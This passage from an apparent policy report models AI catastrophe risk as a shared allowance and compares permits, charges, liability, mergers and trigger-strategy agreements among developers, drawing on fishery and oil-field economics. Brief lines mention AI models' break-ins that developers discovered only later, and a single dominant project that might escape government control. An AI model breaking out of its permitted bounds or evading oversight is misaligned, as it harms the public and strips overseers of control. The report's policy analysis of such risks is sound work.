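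*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes "AI Allowances" under an annual cap on the computing operations that companies use to run models for consumers. It excludes training on the ground that a blanket cap would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. The proposal is meant to improve efficiency, not prevent catastrophe, but its distinction between a cap and a credit programme matters for a risk allowance. A cap limits the total, whereas under a credit programme companies earn tradable credits by staying below a baseline, and the total can keep rising as the industry grows.

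Neither cap would work as a risk allowance without changes. A permit for computing power covers the same number of operations whether a careful developer or a careless one uses it. If the cap allows five large systems a year, and each carries a risk of 0.01 percentage points with good safeguards and 0.05 without, the same permits allow anything from 0.05 to 0.25 points of risk a year. Developers that save money on safeguards can also bid more for permits. An annual cap resets each January, but to stay on the planner's path with δ = 0.95, it would have to shrink by 5% a year, and faster if each operation became riskier. A risk allowance would also need to cover training and internal use.

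Someone must also decide who receives the first permits. If participation is voluntary, each developer has to expect more from its account than from the race. For five equal developers with δ = 0.95, that is easy. Racing gives each one the same payoff as owning 2.6% of the allowance securely, so almost any division that excludes nobody would do. Developers with different patience are harder to satisfy, as the five from the earlier example show:

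| Developer | Discount factor | Part of the allowance it gets in the race | Smallest secure share that is as good for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 55% | 47% |
| B | 0.90 | 24% | 7% |
| C | 0.95 | 12% | 0.2% |
| D | 0.97 | 7% | less than 0.01% |
| E | 0.99 | 2% | practically nothing |

A would refuse an equal fifth, because in the race it gets more than half of everything and cares little about what comes later. The smallest shares the developers would accept add up to about 54% of the allowance, so an agreement is possible, but only if A, the most impatient developer, gets nearly half of the allowance. The tiny figures for D and E depend on how heavily the logarithm penalizes very small draws in the distant future, so they are less reliable than A's. The bargain would be easier if the developers could sell permits to one another, or if a government could impose a division.

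Regulators often allocate by past use. In Alaska, the size of a quota depended on an owner's best five years of halibut landings between 1984 and 1990. Applied to the table, the same rule would give the five developers 55, 24, 12, 7 and 2%, and each would prefer those shares to continued racing. It would also reward the developers that had taken the most risk. A regulator that adopts the rule needs to choose years that are already over, as Alaska did, because a developer that expects this year's draws to count will increase them. For AI, there are only disputed estimates of past draws. An auction doesn't require such a record and gives the public the revenue, though it favours developers with the most cash.

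Newcomers also need shares. If the regulator makes room for them by pooling and re-dividing what other developers have saved, developers have less reason to save. It could instead keep a reserve, or require newcomers to buy permits, as new halibut fishermen must buy quota. The reserve needs dividing too. COSPAR divided its limit but left 12 chances in 100,000 as a common pool for "all other nations", and a single launch with Viking's allocation would have used 10 of them.

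Some projects may use more risk than one developer's share allows. Suppose a 1% allowance gives each of five developers 0.20 percentage points, and A wants to build a system that would use 0.35. A fisherman could wait for next year's quota, but A's share will never be renewed, so A must buy 0.15 points from its rivals or build the system jointly with one of them. Rivals might refuse to sell to a competitor about to overtake them. But developer B would lose customers to A no matter who sold the permits, so if B expects C to sell, it has no reason to refuse the money. Trading can therefore help A build a system that every seller would prefer to keep off the market.

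Finally, an account does not change what a developer gains by being ahead. How much harm this does depends on when the gain comes. If drawing more than a rival wins customers to the same extent every year, it raises the value of every year's draw in the same proportion, so the owner still uses 5% of its account a year. If the market settles early, owners draw faster. Suppose winning customers adds 50% to the payoff from each draw for the first five years, as in the earlier two-year example, and nothing afterwards. Owners with δ = 0.95 then use 30% of the allowance in those five years instead of 23%. If early leadership adds three times the ordinary payoff, they use 54%, compared with the 69% that five rivals use without any shares. In the extreme case where whoever has drawn most by a certain date wins the whole market, every owner may empty its account before that date. The accounts would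 still keep the total within the 1% if somebody closed them when they were empty.

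## Charging developers for the risk they use

Separate accounts stop developers from using the allowance that others have saved. A regulator could instead keep the allowance in common and charge developers for every unit they draw. To slow them to the planner's speed, the charge for each unit has to equal the loss that drawing it causes everyone else who shares the allowance.

### The charge that restores the planner's path

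Suppose all n developers follow the planner's path, each drawing (1 − δ)x/n this year, and developer A considers drawing one small unit more. With the logarithmic payoffs of the fish war, that unit adds n/((1 − δ)x) to A's payoff this year.

That unit will be missing next year, when the allowance would otherwise be δx. Every later draw then shrinks by the fraction 1/(δx). The later years together have the weight δ/(1 − δ), so A loses

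$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{\delta x} = \frac{1}{(1-\delta)\,x}.$$

Each of the other developers loses the same amount. The n losses add up to exactly what A gains, which is why the planner stops at this draw. A counts only its own loss, one nth of the total, and the charge has to supply the rest:

$$\text{charge per unit} = \frac{n-1}{(1-\delta)\,x}.$$

This is (n − 1)/n of the benefit of the last unit. The amounts below are in units of payoff per hundredth of a percentage point, with δ = 0.95 and all of a 1% allowance left.

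| Number of developers | Benefit of the last unit | Loss the developer already counts | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

A sole developer pays nothing, because it bears the whole cost of using up the allowance.

For example, suppose that each of five developers earns log d billion dollars a year from a draw of d hundredths. The charge then starts at $800 million per hundredth and rises by 5.3% a year as the allowance shrinks. Draws fall in proportion, so each developer's bill stays at $800 million a year. When a tenth of the allowance is left, the charge is $8 billion per hundredth, so a regulator that had kept it at $800 million would be charging a tenth of what is needed.

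Rivals still use part of whatever A saves, including 4% in the next year. But a saved unit also lowers next year's charge, and on the planner's path A's gain from the lower charge exactly offsets what it loses to its rivals. So among rules that use a fixed fraction of the remaining limit each year, only the planner's can be an equilibrium.

The government can return the money by paying each developer a fixed $800 million a year. A developer on the planner's path then pays nothing on balance, while one that draws more still pays for the excess. The refund must not depend on the developer's own draws. If the government instead divided its takings equally, A would get back a fifth of everything it paid, and the charge would have to be $1 billion per hundredth to have the same effect. Sorger likewise designs a revenue-neutral scheme of taxes and transfers that supports the cooperative outcome,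 in the model where users also value the stock itself. If developers valued the unused allowance, each would ignore its value to the others, so the charge would have to cover that too.

Developers that earn different amounts from the same draw should pay different rates. Suppose A earns three times as much as each of its four rivals. On the planner's path, the last hundredth is worth $1.4 billion to each developer, but A has more to lose from a smaller allowance later. A already takes into account its own $600 million share of that loss, so it should pay the remaining $800 million. Each rival takes into account only $200 million, so it should pay $1.2 billion. A regulator might find it hard to defend a discount for the largest company, and a uniform charge would be only approximately right.

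### Equilibria that a charge leaves in place

*Tax schemes in a class of differential games* (Akao 2007) studies such taxes for identical users of one resource, including a stock that does not regrow. If a tax supports the planner's path and takes nothing from anyone on that path, it must take the fraction 1 − 1/n of the last unit harvested, the same fraction as above. The simplest scheme takes that fraction of any harvest above the planned amount and makes up the same fraction of any shortfall. With five users, someone who takes two units where the plan allows one keeps 1.2.

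Many taxes meet this condition, and some leave other equilibria in place. Clemhout and Wan proposed one in 1985 for logarithmic payoffs and a stock that does not regrow. Akao shows that this tax makes a user indifferent about which fixed fraction of the stock to use. The planner's path is then an equilibrium, but so is everyone using any other fixed fraction, including the one they used before the tax. The indifference disappears if payoffs differ slightly from logarithmic.

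The simple tax does not always prevent the full-speed race that is possible when η, the elasticity of marginal payoff, is below (n − 1)/n. By Akao's formula, with five developers, η = 0.7 and a discount rate of 5%, the race is still an equilibrium if full-speed use would empty the allowance within 21 months. A larger allowance will eventually shrink to this size, even on the planner's path, and the race then becomes an equilibrium. Another of Akao's taxes, under which a user's net harvest rises less and less as it takes more, rules out the full-speed race. It still permits equilibria in which users take more as the stock becomes scarce and exhaust it in finite time.

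Akao concludes that direct regulation may be more reliable than a tax when users of a shared resource respond to one another. The only tax certain to work takes the whole harvest of anyone who departs from the plan, which is effectively an order to follow it. Tradable permits also work in Akao's model, but only if the government promises to redeem them for a substitute even after the resource has run out. A government could not make that promise for risk without raising the limit, though it could promise to buy back unused permits for cash.

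Competition for customers raises the necessary charge. If drawing more than its rivals adds 50% to A's benefit from each draw every year, and the rivals lose what A gains, the charge for five developers has to start at $1.3 billion per hundredth instead of $800 million. Long describes a fishery where people care about their income relative to others', which requires two taxes, one on output and one on relative profit. Sellers can also use too little of a resource by holding back output to keep prices high. *Optimal taxation in a common resource oligopoly game* finds that a single tax on output, varying with the remaining stock, can correct both overuse and market power among firms that share a renewable resource, but no such tax exists when there are only two firms.

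### A charge or a fixed limit

To set the charge, a regulator has to know how much developers gain from risk. Akao assumes that the government observes everyone's characteristics and actions. A real regulator would have to guess, and developers would have reason to mislead it.

If the regulator sets a schedule of charges meant to keep total use to 1%, but nobody stops developers when they reach that limit, developers have no reason to consider how scarce the allowance is. The charge must therefore equal the full benefit a developer gets from its last unit of risk. For five developers, it starts at $1 billion per hundredth. If developers earn twice as much from risk as the regulator believed, each uses twice as much at every charge, and the total reaches 2%. If they earn half as much, the total is 0.5%. Under a fixed limit, the same mistakes change only the value of a permit, and the total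 stays at 1%.

A charge tied to the remaining allowance partly corrects the regulator's mistake by itself. If the regulator uses the formula above, closes the pool when it is empty and underestimates the benefit by half, five developers use 8.2% of the remaining allowance a year instead of 5%. Without a charge, they use 20.8%. But the charge rises without bound as the allowance runs out, so in effect it is a limit.

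A limit on total use generally works better than a charge when a little more use does much more harm, and a charge works better when every unit does about the same harm. A risk allowance is an extreme example of the first case, because society has declared that it will not accept a risk above 1%.

One could object to a fixed allowance because each hundredth of a percentage point of risk adds the same expected harm. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, each hundredth costs $1 billion in expectation. A regulator who accepted that figure could simply charge it without limiting the total risk. The case for a fixed limit is strongest if people cannot agree on a price for the catastrophe, as they surely could not for human extinction, or if they don't trust officials to keep the price high when companies complain. Long reports that a monopolist who owns a mine can likewise force changes to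 a schedule of future subsidies that the government cannot commit to, and that a subsidy rule tied to the remaining deposit prevents this.

### Liability as a charge paid afterwards

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so no regulator has to estimate the risk in advance. A company that expects to pay compares the cost of caution with the damages multiplied by their probability. A hundredth of a percentage point of risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance, so a charge of $800 million for each hundredth has the same expected cost as a liability of $8 trillion.

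Few if any companies could pay that. If the most a developer can lose is $500 billion, liability costs it an expected $50 million per hundredth of a percentage point of risk, a sixteenth of the charge. The victims bear any losses beyond $500 billion, and those losses don't influence the developer. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. If the catastrophe would also destroy the company, liability gives it no further reason for caution, because it already stood to lose everything. After the worst catastrophes, no court would be left to award damages.

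Friedman (2025), a law student, starts from this problem in the shared liability proposal mentioned earlier, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Friedman compares the resources of AI companies with the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States and the $125 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost. A company that cannot pay for a disaster leaves its victims without compensation and has too little reason to prevent the disaster in the first place. The proposal borrows from the guaranty associations of American states, in which insurers cover the obligations of a member that becomes insolvent.

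If five developers are worth $500 billion each and one of them, A, causes a disaster that costs $2 trillion, A pays everything it has and the other four, if equally risky, pay $375 billion each. These payments fully compensate the victims. But if the damage were on the scale of the pandemic, all five together could pay less than a sixth of it.

Because B, C, D and E would lose money if A were careless, Friedman expects the developers to watch one another, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for controlling AI systems. Companies currently have little reason to develop such tools for others because rivals can easily copy them. Companies might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members with better safeguards. Friedman would exempt safety agreements from antitrust law to remove doubt about whether competitors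 may make them. Friedman wrote in October 2025 that commercial insurance against AI catastrophes might become available.

The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the other developers pay only after the responsible company has paid all it can, so that company loses as much as it would without the scheme. Waiting for bankruptcy has drawbacks, since the failing company might be close to an important safety advance, or a less careful competitor might buy its assets. Friedman therefore also considers starting the payments earlier, as loans that the company must repay. The other developers, rather than the public, would pay for any remaining moral hazard, which gives them more reason to monitor one another.

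But the same rule means that the scheme doesn't directly change A's incentives when A decides how much risk to take. In the example, each hundredth that A draws still costs A $50 million in expectation, and it now costs the other four $37.5 million each. The scheme therefore works only if the other four can get A to change its behaviour. Each of them would also prefer that the other three do the expensive work of checking, although an insurer they owned together could share that cost. Friedman adds that the scheme requires courts to find AI companies liable. If they rarely do, no company has much reason to fear paying for another's damages.

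### Two remedies for a race to deploy

In the race between two players that Tan analyses, the shared loss C drops out of each player's decision. Tan proposes to restore it with a private liability that only the first to deploy would pay. If that liability is L, the first player deploys when the system is worth more than

$$\frac{K+(1-p)\,L}{p},$$

where K is again the cost of deployment and p the chance that the system is safe. The planner's threshold is (K + 2(1 − p)C)/p, so the two match when L = 2C.

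The usual rule would make a player pay only for the harm to others, which is C. Tan's figure is twice as large because a player in this race expects its rival to deploy anyway, so it ignores even its own loss. If the rival deploys with only probability q when A waits, A counts part of its own loss and the liability needed falls to (1 + q)C. At q = 0 the liability is C, half of the total loss, just as the charge on the allowance covers half of the benefit when there are two developers.

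With the earlier numbers (p = 0.9, K = $90 billion and C = $9 trillion), the liability would be $18 trillion. Tan concedes that nobody could put up such a sum and treats the result as a guide to the direction of change. A liability of $1 trillion would raise the threshold from $100 billion to $211 billion, still far below the planner's $2.1 trillion. For disasters that people survive, C is smaller, so the rule gives a more realistic target.

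Tan would make the developer deposit the money beforehand, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, to avoid having to collect it after a catastrophe. The developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan's formula does not reflect this rule, because it multiplies L by the chance of failure, which suits a payment due only after a failure. If the developer always loses the deposit when it deploys without a certificate, a deposit of 2(1 − p)C is enough. In the example that is $1.8 trillion, a tenth of the original figure. This is still enormous, and the scheme depends on a certifier who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

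Tan's remedy works because only one player is liable. Friedman's scheme spreads the liability, which weakens its effect in this kind of race. With the five developers worth $500 billion each and a survivable disaster that costs the public $2 trillion, a developer that is certain a rival will otherwise go first deploys at $156 billion under ordinary liability. Under shared liability it deploys at $114 billion, because it would owe $375 billion if it let the rival go first and the rival's system failed. Shared liability would work better if the developers' agreements could make it doubtful that the rival would go ahead.

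Tan's second remedy gives the loser a share S of the prize. Players then gain less from being first, and the threshold becomes K/((1 − 2S)p).

| Loser's share of the prize | System value at which a player deploys |
|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion |
| 25% | $200 billion |
| 40% | $500 billion |
| 47.6% | $2,100 billion (the planner's threshold) |
| 50% | never in order to be first |

The effect is small until the shares are nearly equal. With equal shares, a player would rather let its rival pay for deployment, and Tan argues that players would then decide whether to deploy by weighing the system's value against its danger. Such sharing is modeled on the "windfall clause" that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a commitment to redistribute extreme profits from AI. Tan would set the share higher than the formula requires, because delay only postpones the benefits, while deploying too early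 could be catastrophic.

Tan recommends combining a deposit with sharing the prize, since a deposit alone leaves the whole prize to the winner. A player who believes that losing the race means losing its independence may forfeit any deposit it can afford. Inspections of each side's progress would reduce the pressure early in the race, but a player who learned that its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. It would have less reason to do so if the prize were shared.

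However, the assumption that makes sharing necessary also makes it hard to enforce. In Tan's account, the first to deploy a safe system dominates its rival militarily and economically. A winner that powerful could refuse to pay. The clause is more credible between companies under one government, which could seize the winner's profits, than between rival states.

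## Putting the whole allowance under one owner

A developer that had the whole allowance to itself would need no charge to slow it down. Five rivals could achieve this by merging. Together they would use 5% of the remaining allowance a year instead of 20.8%, without schedules, separate accounts or taxes. Each would be much better off than in the race, but the merger is hard to achieve because a developer that stayed out would do even better.

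### Why the last developer stays out

Suppose that m of the five developers merge, split the group's draws equally and choose them to maximise their combined payoff. With logarithmic payoffs, splitting a draw among m members lowers each member's payoff by the constant log m, which does not change the best rule, so the group behaves exactly like one developer. If four merge, the allowance has two users, and each takes 4.8% of what remains each year. Over all time, the fifth developer gets half of the allowance and each member of the group gets an eighth.

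The fish war section expressed payoffs as the permanent change in every draw that would be equally good or bad. The same method works here. If a developer in the full merger scores 1, the others score

$$\text{outsider: } \frac{5}{q^{20}} \qquad \text{member: } \frac{5}{m\,q^{20}} \qquad \text{with } q = 1 + 0.05\,(5-m).$$

The table multiplies these scores by 100.

| Developers that merge | Part of the remainder used each year | Each member | Each outsider |
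|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | – | 13 |
| 2 | 17.4% | 15 | 31 |
| 3 | 13.6% | 25 | 74 |
| 4 | 9.5% | 47 | 188 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 100 | – |

If four developers merge, the fifth does as well as it would in the full merger with each of its draws 88% larger. A member that leaves while the rest stay together gets the outsider's score from the row above. Leaving raises a member's score from 100 to 188 in the full merger, from 47 to 74 in a group of four, and from 25 to 31 in a group of three. Only a group of two is stable, because leaving it lowers a member's score from 15 to 13. Even so, a merger of two raises the partners' scores by only about a sixth, while more than doubling everyone else's.

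Patience hardly changes the incentive to stay out of a merger. At any discount factor δ, the fifth developer does at least about 84% better by staying out of a merger of the other four than by joining it. If δ is below about 0.87, even a merger of just two of the five leaves those two worse off. The number of developers matters more. If there were only two, they would gladly merge, but with three, the third does 13% better by staying out than by joining.

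The test assumes that nobody else leaves afterwards. A member of a group of four might expect its departure to lead others to leave until only two remained together. It would then end up with 31 instead of 47, so it would stay. The full merger fails even if developers consider whether others would follow them out, because a developer that leaves it can count on the other four to stay together.

The five could agree that the merger takes effect only if everyone joins. But if one refused, the other four would get 47 by merging without it and only 13 by racing, so it could reasonably doubt that they would abandon the merger. The four could also offer it a larger share to join. It would want about 38% of all the draws instead of 20%, which would still leave the others with 78 each. However, every developer could hold out for the larger share, and five shares of 38% add up to 188% of the allowance.

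### How often oil companies managed it

American oil companies faced this problem for much of the twentieth century, because several of them often held leases above one reservoir and raced to pump it. Fast pumping wastes the underground pressure that pushes oil to the surface. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) cites official estimates from the 1920s that competing companies recovered only 20–25% of the oil, when controlled pumping could have recovered 85–90%. The complete remedy is unitisation, in which one company operates the whole field and the others receive fixed shares of the net revenue. By 1947, companies had fully unitised only 12 of some 3,000 American fields, although they stood to gain far more oil and better-timed production.

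The hardest part was agreeing on the shares. In *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, Libecap and Wiggins (1985) explain that once one company runs a field, nobody can tell which lease the oil would otherwise have come from. The owners therefore have to fix their shares permanently, using estimates made beforehand, and each knows its own wells better than its neighbours do. On the Prentice field in Texas, the companies' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60–100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

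A company that privately thought its lease was worth more than the public estimate had reason to wait for a better offer. Small companies with one very productive lease were the most likely to hold out. If a large company with leases all over the field held out to gain on one of them, it would lose as much on others as the pressure fell.

The rules for forming a unit differed widely between the main oil regions that Libecap and Wiggins compared:

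| | When owners could unitise a field | Who had to agree | Share of output from fully unitised fields, 1948 | Same, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | During exploration | A majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63% of operators, weighted by acreage (85% until 1951) | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

On federal land, companies usually formed a unit and agreed to divide costs and returns by acreage before anyone had found oil, so nobody knew whether that formula favoured them. The government also rewarded companies for joining. It extended their leases and exempted them from a limit on how much land they could hold. Where companies had developed a federal field before they negotiated, talks dragged on and often broke down, as they did in Texas. This suggests that early agreement mattered more than federal ownership.

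Oklahoma's rule let a large majority of owners force the rest to join a unit, and about half of the unitised fields in a sample of 261 there lacked unanimous support. In Texas, companies built partial units around the owners who refused. The Slaughter field had 28 partial units, and the operators drilled 427 extra wells along the boundaries, at about $360,000 each, to stop oil from crossing.

Libecap and Wiggins estimate that, after allowing for the size and age of the fields, the unitised share in 1975 was 59 percentage points higher in Wyoming than in Texas, and 14 points higher in Oklahoma. With only three regions, the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of other regional differences. Small companies, for example, were politically stronger in Texas, where they blocked compulsory unitisation for decades. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that the relative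 influence of large and small companies explains only part of the contrast between Texas and Oklahoma, and that patterns of land ownership also played a role.

Even limits on pumping, a much smaller step than a merger, depended on how few companies were involved. In their 1984 paper, Libecap and Wiggins compared five fields discovered between 1926 and 1930. They expressed each field's concentration of ownership as the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it. At Yates in Texas, where that number was 1.9, the companies agreed on limits within two months. At Oklahoma City it was 5.0, and an early agreement weakened when small companies moved in. At Seminole and Hendrick, with 14 and 10, only the state could impose limits. In East Texas, with about 65, limits worked only when troops occupied the field or during a period of federal controls in 1933. Five fields can't establish an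 exact threshold, but five equal-sized AI developers would be close to the largest number at which the oil companies managed to agree without a government.

AI developers negotiating today would be like oil companies that have already drilled. Each knows more than its rivals about its unreleased models, and one that believes it is about to take the lead has reason to hold out. Agreement might be easier to reach on a technology that nobody has started to build, as it was on unexplored land, but the developers would have to accept their shares before they knew which of them would do well.

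### Partial mergers can make things worse

In the merger table, every partial merger slows the use of the allowance, but this may not hold if the users also sell in the same market. In Sinn's model, oil companies sell at a common price and share fields where oil leaks from one holding to the next. When a large company sells another barrel, it earns less than the price, because the sale also lowers what it gets for its other barrels. When a barrel leaks away, the company loses the full price, because a neighbour sells the barrel and pushes the price down anyway. The larger a company's share of the market, the more a leak costs it compared with a sale, and the faster it pumps.

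Merging companies from different fields therefore speeds up use, because it increases their market shares without reducing leakage. If companies instead swap holdings so that fewer of them share each field, use slows down. Merging neighbours on one field reduces leakage but also increases market shares, so it can either slow use or speed it up. Suppose that five equal companies share one field and that demand falls by 0.8% when the price rises by 1%. The interest rate is 5%, and 8% of any oil a company leaves in the ground leaks to its neighbours each year. By Sinn's formulas, if nobody stores oil above ground, the companies use 12.5% of the stock a year. If mergers leave two equal companies, leakage falls to 5% a year, but use rises to 14.7%.

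Sinn concludes that a merger on one field is desirable only if it unites all the companies there. For AI, that would mean uniting everyone who draws on the same allowance. If the United States and China each had their own allowance, a merger between an American and a Chinese developer would resemble the merger across fields, and in Sinn's model it would speed up use of the allowances in both countries.

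### Proposals for a single AI project

The proposal closest to a full merger is the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set out in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. The ban would forbid the fifth developer to work outside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues left open whether states would agree to this.

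Other proposals would leave rivals in place. In 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If the programme combined four American developers and one Chinese rival remained, total use in the basic model would fall from 20.8% to 9.5% of the remaining allowance a year, and the rival would get half of the allowance. In 2025 the European Commission compared its planned AI computing centres to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together. Those centres would help more organisations build large models, which would add users of the allowance. No government is publicly known to have started a project that takes over the work of the leading companies.

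In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the basic model, this would be a merger of two developers, and the three remaining rivals would gain the most from it. The trigger also comes late. Five rivals use half of the allowance in three years, so if a developer stops only when another is two years from success, there may be little of the allowance left to save.

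Like the oil companies on federal land, OpenAI made its promise early, but it left the terms to be negotiated once it knew who was ahead. OpenAI would also presumably decide whether the other project was careful enough. Several company heads have suggested that their own systems are the safest, and a developer that believes this may never judge a rival careful enough.

The promise's status is now uncertain. On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (2026). Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reports that they no longer include the promise, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman contrasts power held by a few with power spread among many, and OpenAI says it aims for the second. Euronews also reports that he compared AGI to a "ring of power" on his blog and argued that the only solution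 was to share the technology broadly, "for no one to have the ring".

That is an argument against a single owner, but it doesn't mean Altman favours more rivals. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he does not offer competing providers as an alternative. He focuses on giving people access to the technology, which a single developer could also do.

### Competition law

A private merger would also have to get past competition law. The US Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American authorities add up the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent, and presume that a merger is illegal if it raises this index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. Five developers with equal market shares start at 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two merge, the index rises by 800 to 2,800, so the authorities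 would presume that even this merger, the only stable one in the basic model, is illegal. The companies could try to rebut the presumption, but a merger of all five would remove competition altogether.

Oil companies met the same obstacle in Texas, where antitrust law in effect prohibited unitisation until 1949. The companies at Yates had a private agreement that was working, but they asked the state to enforce it because they feared prosecution.

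AI developers have more room to work together on research. Under a US law of 1984, widened in 1993, joint research ventures that notify the government are protected from the triple damages usual in antitrust cases, but the law doesn't authorise competitors to divide up a market or stop competing. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements approved by the government. AI developers don't appear to have a general exemption. A government could create one only for companies that joined a common project, much as the US once let oil companies exceed the limit on how much land they could lease only if they unitised their leases.

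### The case against a single owner

A sole owner would have no competitors in selling its products, so it could charge customers more. Harstad and Liski show that an owner with market power may also hold back a resource to keep its buyers from investing in substitutes. With AI, the substitutes might include simpler and safer systems, so society could become more dependent on the owner's products.

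A single project would also have fewer independent checks. Anthropic began to look for its models' break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and a sole developer would have no rival to alert it. Rivals use different safety methods, so a flaw in one company's method need not affect the others. But inspectors would have only one set of records to check, and nobody would have to divide responsibility for a risk that several developers created together. The project could share its safety research internally without helping a competitor. Thieves would have fewer targets, but they might get everything in a single theft.

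The most serious objection is that a body that alone controlled the most capable AI systems might escape the control of the governments that set it up, or help one of them escape the control of its voters. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson of the research organisation Forethought judged that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The planner in the fish war takes the limit as given, but an owner this powerful might raise it.

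The harm a single owner would have to do to outweigh its benefits depends on whether anyone enforces a limit. Under an enforced 1% limit, a merger only postpones the risk and adds any danger from concentrated power. Without an enforced limit, a merger could reduce the total. In the earlier example, five rivals ran a 39% chance of catastrophe over fifty years, against just under 10% on the planner's path, so the danger from concentrated power would have to reach roughly 30 percentage points to cancel the gain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when fewer firms share the same resources, they spend more of them on safety, which is another reason to favour a merger in this case. But the lower figure comes from counting only the five developers' losses, and a single owner would have no more reason than they had to count the harm to everybody else.

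## Agreements kept by the threat of renewed racing

In the merger example, the fifth developer scored 188 by staying out and would have scored 100 by joining. If the other four had threatened to race unless it joined, and had meant it, staying out would have left it with 13. Such a threat can sustain an agreement without an owner, a regulator or a charge. Economists call this a trigger strategy. Each developer holds back as long as all the others do, and goes back to drawing without restraint once someone breaks the agreement.

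The Markov equilibrium of the fish war excludes threats to resume racing. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game: The Cold Fish War*, lets the countries remember past catches. They agree on the fraction of the stock that each will take, and if either takes more, both return to the fish war permanently. Amir and Nannerup, who retell the analysis, note that every agreement this threat can support leaves the countries at least as well off as the fish war. The threat can support the joint managers' catch only if the countries are patient enough. By Cave's inequality, as Amir and Nannerup give it, two countries whose fish regrow with α = 0.5 need a discount factor of at least about 0.55.

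### How patient the developers must be

The condition is simpler for the allowance. Suppose n developers follow the planner's path and A considers breaking the agreement this year, year 0. The others' planned draws leave a fraction p/n of the allowance, where p = 1 + (n − 1)δ. As in the fish war, A's best reply is to take a fraction 1 − δ of what is left, which is p times its planned draw. With five developers and δ = 0.95, A draws 4.8% of the allowance instead of 1%.

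From year 1 on, everyone races. The allowance then shrinks each year by the factor δ/q instead of δ, where q = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − δ), or 1.2 in the example. In year k, A's draw is therefore

$$\frac{p}{q^{k}}$$

times what the agreement would have given it. In the example that is 4.8 times in year 0, 1.9 times in year 5, 0.8 times in year 10 and 0.13 times in year 20.

Payoffs are logarithms of draws, so the breach changes A's payoff in year k by log p − k log q. If the weight on each year falls by the factor δ, the average of k is δ/(1 − δ). A gains nothing by breaking the agreement as long as log p is no greater than that average times log q, or

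$$\delta\,\log\bigl(1+(n-1)(1-\delta)\bigr)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\log\bigl(1+(n-1)\delta\bigr).$$

Swapping δ and 1 − δ swaps the two sides of the condition, so the sides are equal at δ = 0.5. The condition holds whenever δ is above 0.5 and fails whenever it is below, because log(1 + (n − 1)z)/z falls as z rises. The threshold is the same for any number of developers. With more rivals, A can take a larger multiple of its planned draw, but the race that follows is also faster, and the two effects balance at δ = 0.5.

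At δ = 0.95 the threat is very strong. Breaking the agreement is as bad for A as cutting every planned draw by 85%, which is hardly better than racing from the start. But this result again depends on payoffs in the distant future. For about 22 years after the breach, A's cumulative discounted payoff is higher than it would have been under the agreement, so a company that looked only two decades ahead would break it.

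### How long a breach may go unseen

The others can respond only after they notice the breach. If that takes h years, one round of the game lasts h years, and the condition becomes δʰ ≥ 0.5, where δ is the weight given to a payoff one year later. A δ of 0.95 allows a delay of up to 13.5 years, and a δ of 0.7 allows only 1.9.

Assuming logarithmic payoffs also makes this agreement look easier to sustain. If η, the elasticity of marginal payoff, is 0.7 instead of 1, developers can tolerate making no draws in later years, so the threat of renewed racing deters them less. Five developers then need a discount factor of about 0.73 per round, which roughly halves the delays they can tolerate.

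| Discount factor per year | Longest delay with logarithmic payoffs | Longest delay for five developers with η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.90 | 6.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.80 | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.70 | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |

These delays seem long compared with the week to eleven months that developers took in 2026 to discover what their own systems had done. But companies under pressure have discount factors below 0.95. If each had a 10% chance of closing every year, the factor would fall to 0.855 and the logarithmic limit to 4.4 years. Developers also differ in patience. In the earlier example, developer A had a factor of 0.80 and four more patient rivals. It would stop racing only for at least 47% of the allowance, so no threat of a race would hold it to an equal fifth.

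The table assumes that developers who have started to race also see one another's draws only after the same delay. If they could check the balance every year once the agreement had collapsed, they would race faster and the threat of racing would be stronger. At δ = 0.95, it would deter a breach that stayed hidden for up to 58 years. This is because rivals who notice nothing behave like rivals bound to schedules, against whom a developer does not gain by overdrawing. This no longer holds once a developer can use the hidden years to get ahead of its rivals.

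### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

After a breach, each developer does best to race if it expects the others to race. But all five would be better off if the others forgave A and all returned to the planner's path, however much of the allowance is left. The four developers in the merger example face the same temptation, so the fifth could doubt their threat.

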